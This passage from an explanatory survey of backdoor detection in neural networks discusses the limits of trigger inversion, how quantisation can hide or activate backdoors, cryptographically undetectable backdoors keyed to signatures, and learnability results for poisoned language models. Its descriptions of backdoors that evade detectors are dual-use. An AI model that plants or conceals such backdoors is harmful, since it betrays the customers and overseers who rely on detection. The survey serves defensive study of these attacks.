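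Unreliable triggers, like triggers that affect only some classes, are a problem for Neural Cleanse because its search probably needs a larger pattern to convert 99% of images.

Reese and colleagues list several limits of trigger inversion, including multiple triggers for one target, triggers that are large or inconsistent in the network's internal features, and triggers that resemble ordinary data. They also list the computing power and careful tuning that the search needs.

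### Compressed models

The TrojAI results do not cover quantisation, which many models go through before use. Quantisation stores a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. With 8 bits, a common method divides the largest weight by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of that step. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.4567 becomes 0.46. With 4 bits, the step is about 0.18, and the same weight becomes 0.54.

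*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five defences on two backdoored ResNet-18 networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on traffic signs, both with a 3-by-3 white square as the trigger. It reports that after 8-bit quantisation no defence detected either backdoor, although the backdoors still worked on more than 99% of images. This is narrow evidence that quantisation defeats detection, because there were only two models and four of the five defences had detected neither backdoor before quantisation. Neural Cleanse had detected both, so the overall detection rate fell from 2 in 10 to 0 in 10.

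The other four defences had already failed at full precision. Two of them, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, search training data for poisoned examples, but the published protocol gives every defence only clean data, which would leave these two with nothing to find.

| Model | Precision | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | detected |
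| CIFAR-10 | 8 bits | 90.8% | 99.8% | missed |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 bits, simulated | 52.7% | 91.0% | missed |
| Traffic signs | 32 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | detected |
| Traffic signs | 8 bits | 96.0% | 99.4% | missed |
| Traffic signs | 4 bits, simulated | 95.6% | 99.3% | detected |

At full precision, the target class in the CIFAR-10 model had a reconstructed trigger of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, every class had a trigger of size 27.9, so there was no outlier. Pandey and Ye think that rounding the weights creates flat regions and jumps in the loss, which lead the search to the same poor solution for every class.

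A simpler explanation is that the search received no gradient from the network. PyTorch's 8-bit layers are made for running a model and generally don't pass gradients back. The search would then respond only to the size penalty, which is the same for every class. The 4-bit results support this explanation. In those tests, Pandey and Ye rounded the weights much more coarsely but calculated with ordinary 32-bit numbers, and Neural Cleanse still found the traffic-sign backdoor. It missed the one in CIFAR-10, but that model had lost too much accuracy to be useful. If this explanation is right, a defender could convert the 8-bit weights back to 32-bit numbers and search as usual.

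Pandey and Ye recommend scanning a model before quantising it. That avoids the problem they found, but an attacker can also design a backdoor that stays inactive until someone quantises the model. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) reports that ABS and MNTD both failed on quantised models with such backdoors, in tests that used a plain white square as an easy trigger. Scanning both before and after quantising is therefore safer.

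### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better software might fix the quantisation problem, but no practical detector can find some backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input so that the classifier changes its answer. In the paper's example, a bank buys a model for approving loans, and the company sells applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

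They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved two kinds of result, one of which applies to any model and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, which nobody can forge without the key. A defender who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the defender make new ones. This proof doesn't cover most trigger searches, because they inspect the model's weights.

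The other result does cover that defender, but only for two simple types of model. In both, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the rest. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but chooses the "random" weights to hide a key. The defender can't detect this even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

For the first type of model, random Fourier features, the proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which holds if certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, it assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding, in noisy data, a direction that involves only a few variables. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible with other popular training methods.

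They suggest defences that don't require detection. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company followed the agreed procedure, though producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training. The customer could also add noise to every input to drown out the attacker's changes. This works if the customer knows how large the changes are, but an attacker who expects the noise can make larger ones. Further training may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

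### Backdoors planted through poisoned data

These proofs involve attackers who tamper with a model's structure or its random numbers. Most backdoors in this field come from poisoned training data instead, and Goldwasser and colleagues themselves think that such backdoors probably aren't undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can use the labels of poisoned examples to teach a model the rule for which inputs count as triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn that rule too.

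The central argument is short. Let S be the attacker's training examples, each labelled as triggered or not, and let Train be the training procedure. Define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B is 1 if the trained model's backdoor responds to input x and 0 otherwise. If the attack worked, h is a good copy of the attacker's rule. Suppose the model responds to 95% of triggered inputs and wrongly responds to 1% of the others. If half the inputs carry triggers, h is wrong on 3% of them. A defender with a fresh sample of the same size and kind can run the same procedure and expect an equally good copy.

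It follows that a rule too hard to learn from examples can't be planted this way, because planting it would amount to learning it. Kaneko also gives a general bound on the number of examples a defender needs:

m = O((d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε)

Here ε is the error the defender accepts, δ is the chance of failure, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different rules the defender's type of model can represent. The bound assumes that this type of model can represent the attacker's rule and that the defender has an efficient way to fit it. For a large language model, d is so large that the bound is of little use, and the comparison with the attacker's sample is more informative.

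Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When Kaneko based the rule on a problem that cryptographers believe is hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

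The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone checking a downloaded model lacks. Kaneko suggests that these could come from deliberate testing or investigating an attack. In one set of experiments, labels from an existing trigger-inversion method were good enough for moderately complex rules, though more complex rules required more labels. Kaneko also states that the results concern reconstructing the full rule, not detecting a backdoor, finding one working trigger or removing the backdoor.

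Kaneko's theorem doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, because it covers only attackers whose secret rule reaches the model through labels alone, on the same kind of inputs that the backdoor later faces. It doesn't cover a company that also chooses the random numbers or edits the weights, or an attacker who optimises the poisoned inputs against a secret key.

### How many queries a search needs

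A defender often needs only one working trigger rather than the full rule. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) ask how many queries to a model a defender needs to find any trigger with a high enough attack success rate. In their setting, the defender sees only the predicted label, but knows the target class and has a list of candidate triggers and possible models.

In one example, there are 24 possible models and 24 candidate triggers, and each trigger works on exactly one model. Trying triggers one by one and noting only whether each works takes 23 queries in the worst case, because if the first 23 fail, the last must be right.

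The labels returned by failed triggers can speed this up. Suppose 16 of the models are numbered 0 to 15, and a failed trigger returns label 1 or 2 depending on one binary digit of the model's number. Four such queries reveal all four digits and therefore the right trigger. The remaining eight models return other labels and also take at most four queries.

Hwang and Seok then rearrange which models return which labels. Every trigger still works on the same model as before, and each query still produces each label for the same number of models. But now there is a group of eight models from which a query can single out at most one, so the defender may need seven queries. The gap grows quickly with the number of possible models:

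| Possible models | Informative labels | Rearranged labels | Only "works" or "fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

Hwang and Seok trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that behaved as the first three rows require. A trigger's success rate and the overall frequency of each label therefore don't together determine how hard the trigger is to find. These examples are artificial, however, and don't show how many queries it would take to find a typical backdoor's trigger.

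For comparison, Hwang and Seok also calculate how many queries are enough if the defender simply tries triggers at random. Let ρ be the share of candidates that work well enough, δ the acceptable chance of failure, and η the smallest gap between any candidate's success rate and the required rate. It is enough to try

L = log(2/δ) / ρ candidates on r = log(4L/δ) / (2η²) images each

with both numbers rounded up. If 1% of candidates work, δ is 5% and η is 0.2, this means 369 candidates on 129 images each, or about 47,600 queries. If only one exact 4-by-4 colour patch worked, ρ would be below 10^−115 and random search would be hopeless. Trigger search is feasible because backdoors usually respond to many patterns besides the planted one, and because gradients or probabilities show which changes help.

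### Guarantees for detectors in use

None of these theorems limits how often Neural Cleanse, K-Arm or EX-RAY misses a backdoor or raises a false alarm. Kaneko assumes the defender has labelled triggers, which these detectors lack. Hwang and Seok count queries to a model that returns only labels, while these detectors use the network's gradients. Goldwasser and colleagues' result for defenders who can see the weights applies to every efficient detector, but it limits only what a detector can achieve against certain attacks.

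Some detectors have partial guarantees. UMD's threshold controls the false-alarm rate if the values for clean models follow a bell curve. The BAIT paper proves that the next words of a planted target text keep a high average probability, but the proof relies on specific assumptions about how the attacker trained the model and requires enough prompts to measure that average accurately.

Otherwise, a user has to rely on measured error rates. The hidden test set of August 2020 contained 72 clean models. If a detector raises no false alarm on any of them, its true false-alarm rate is below about 4% at 95% confidence. This calculation works for any detector and any type of network, but it assumes that the user's model comes from the same source as the test models. The results across TrojAI's rounds show how much accuracy a detector can lose when that isn't true.
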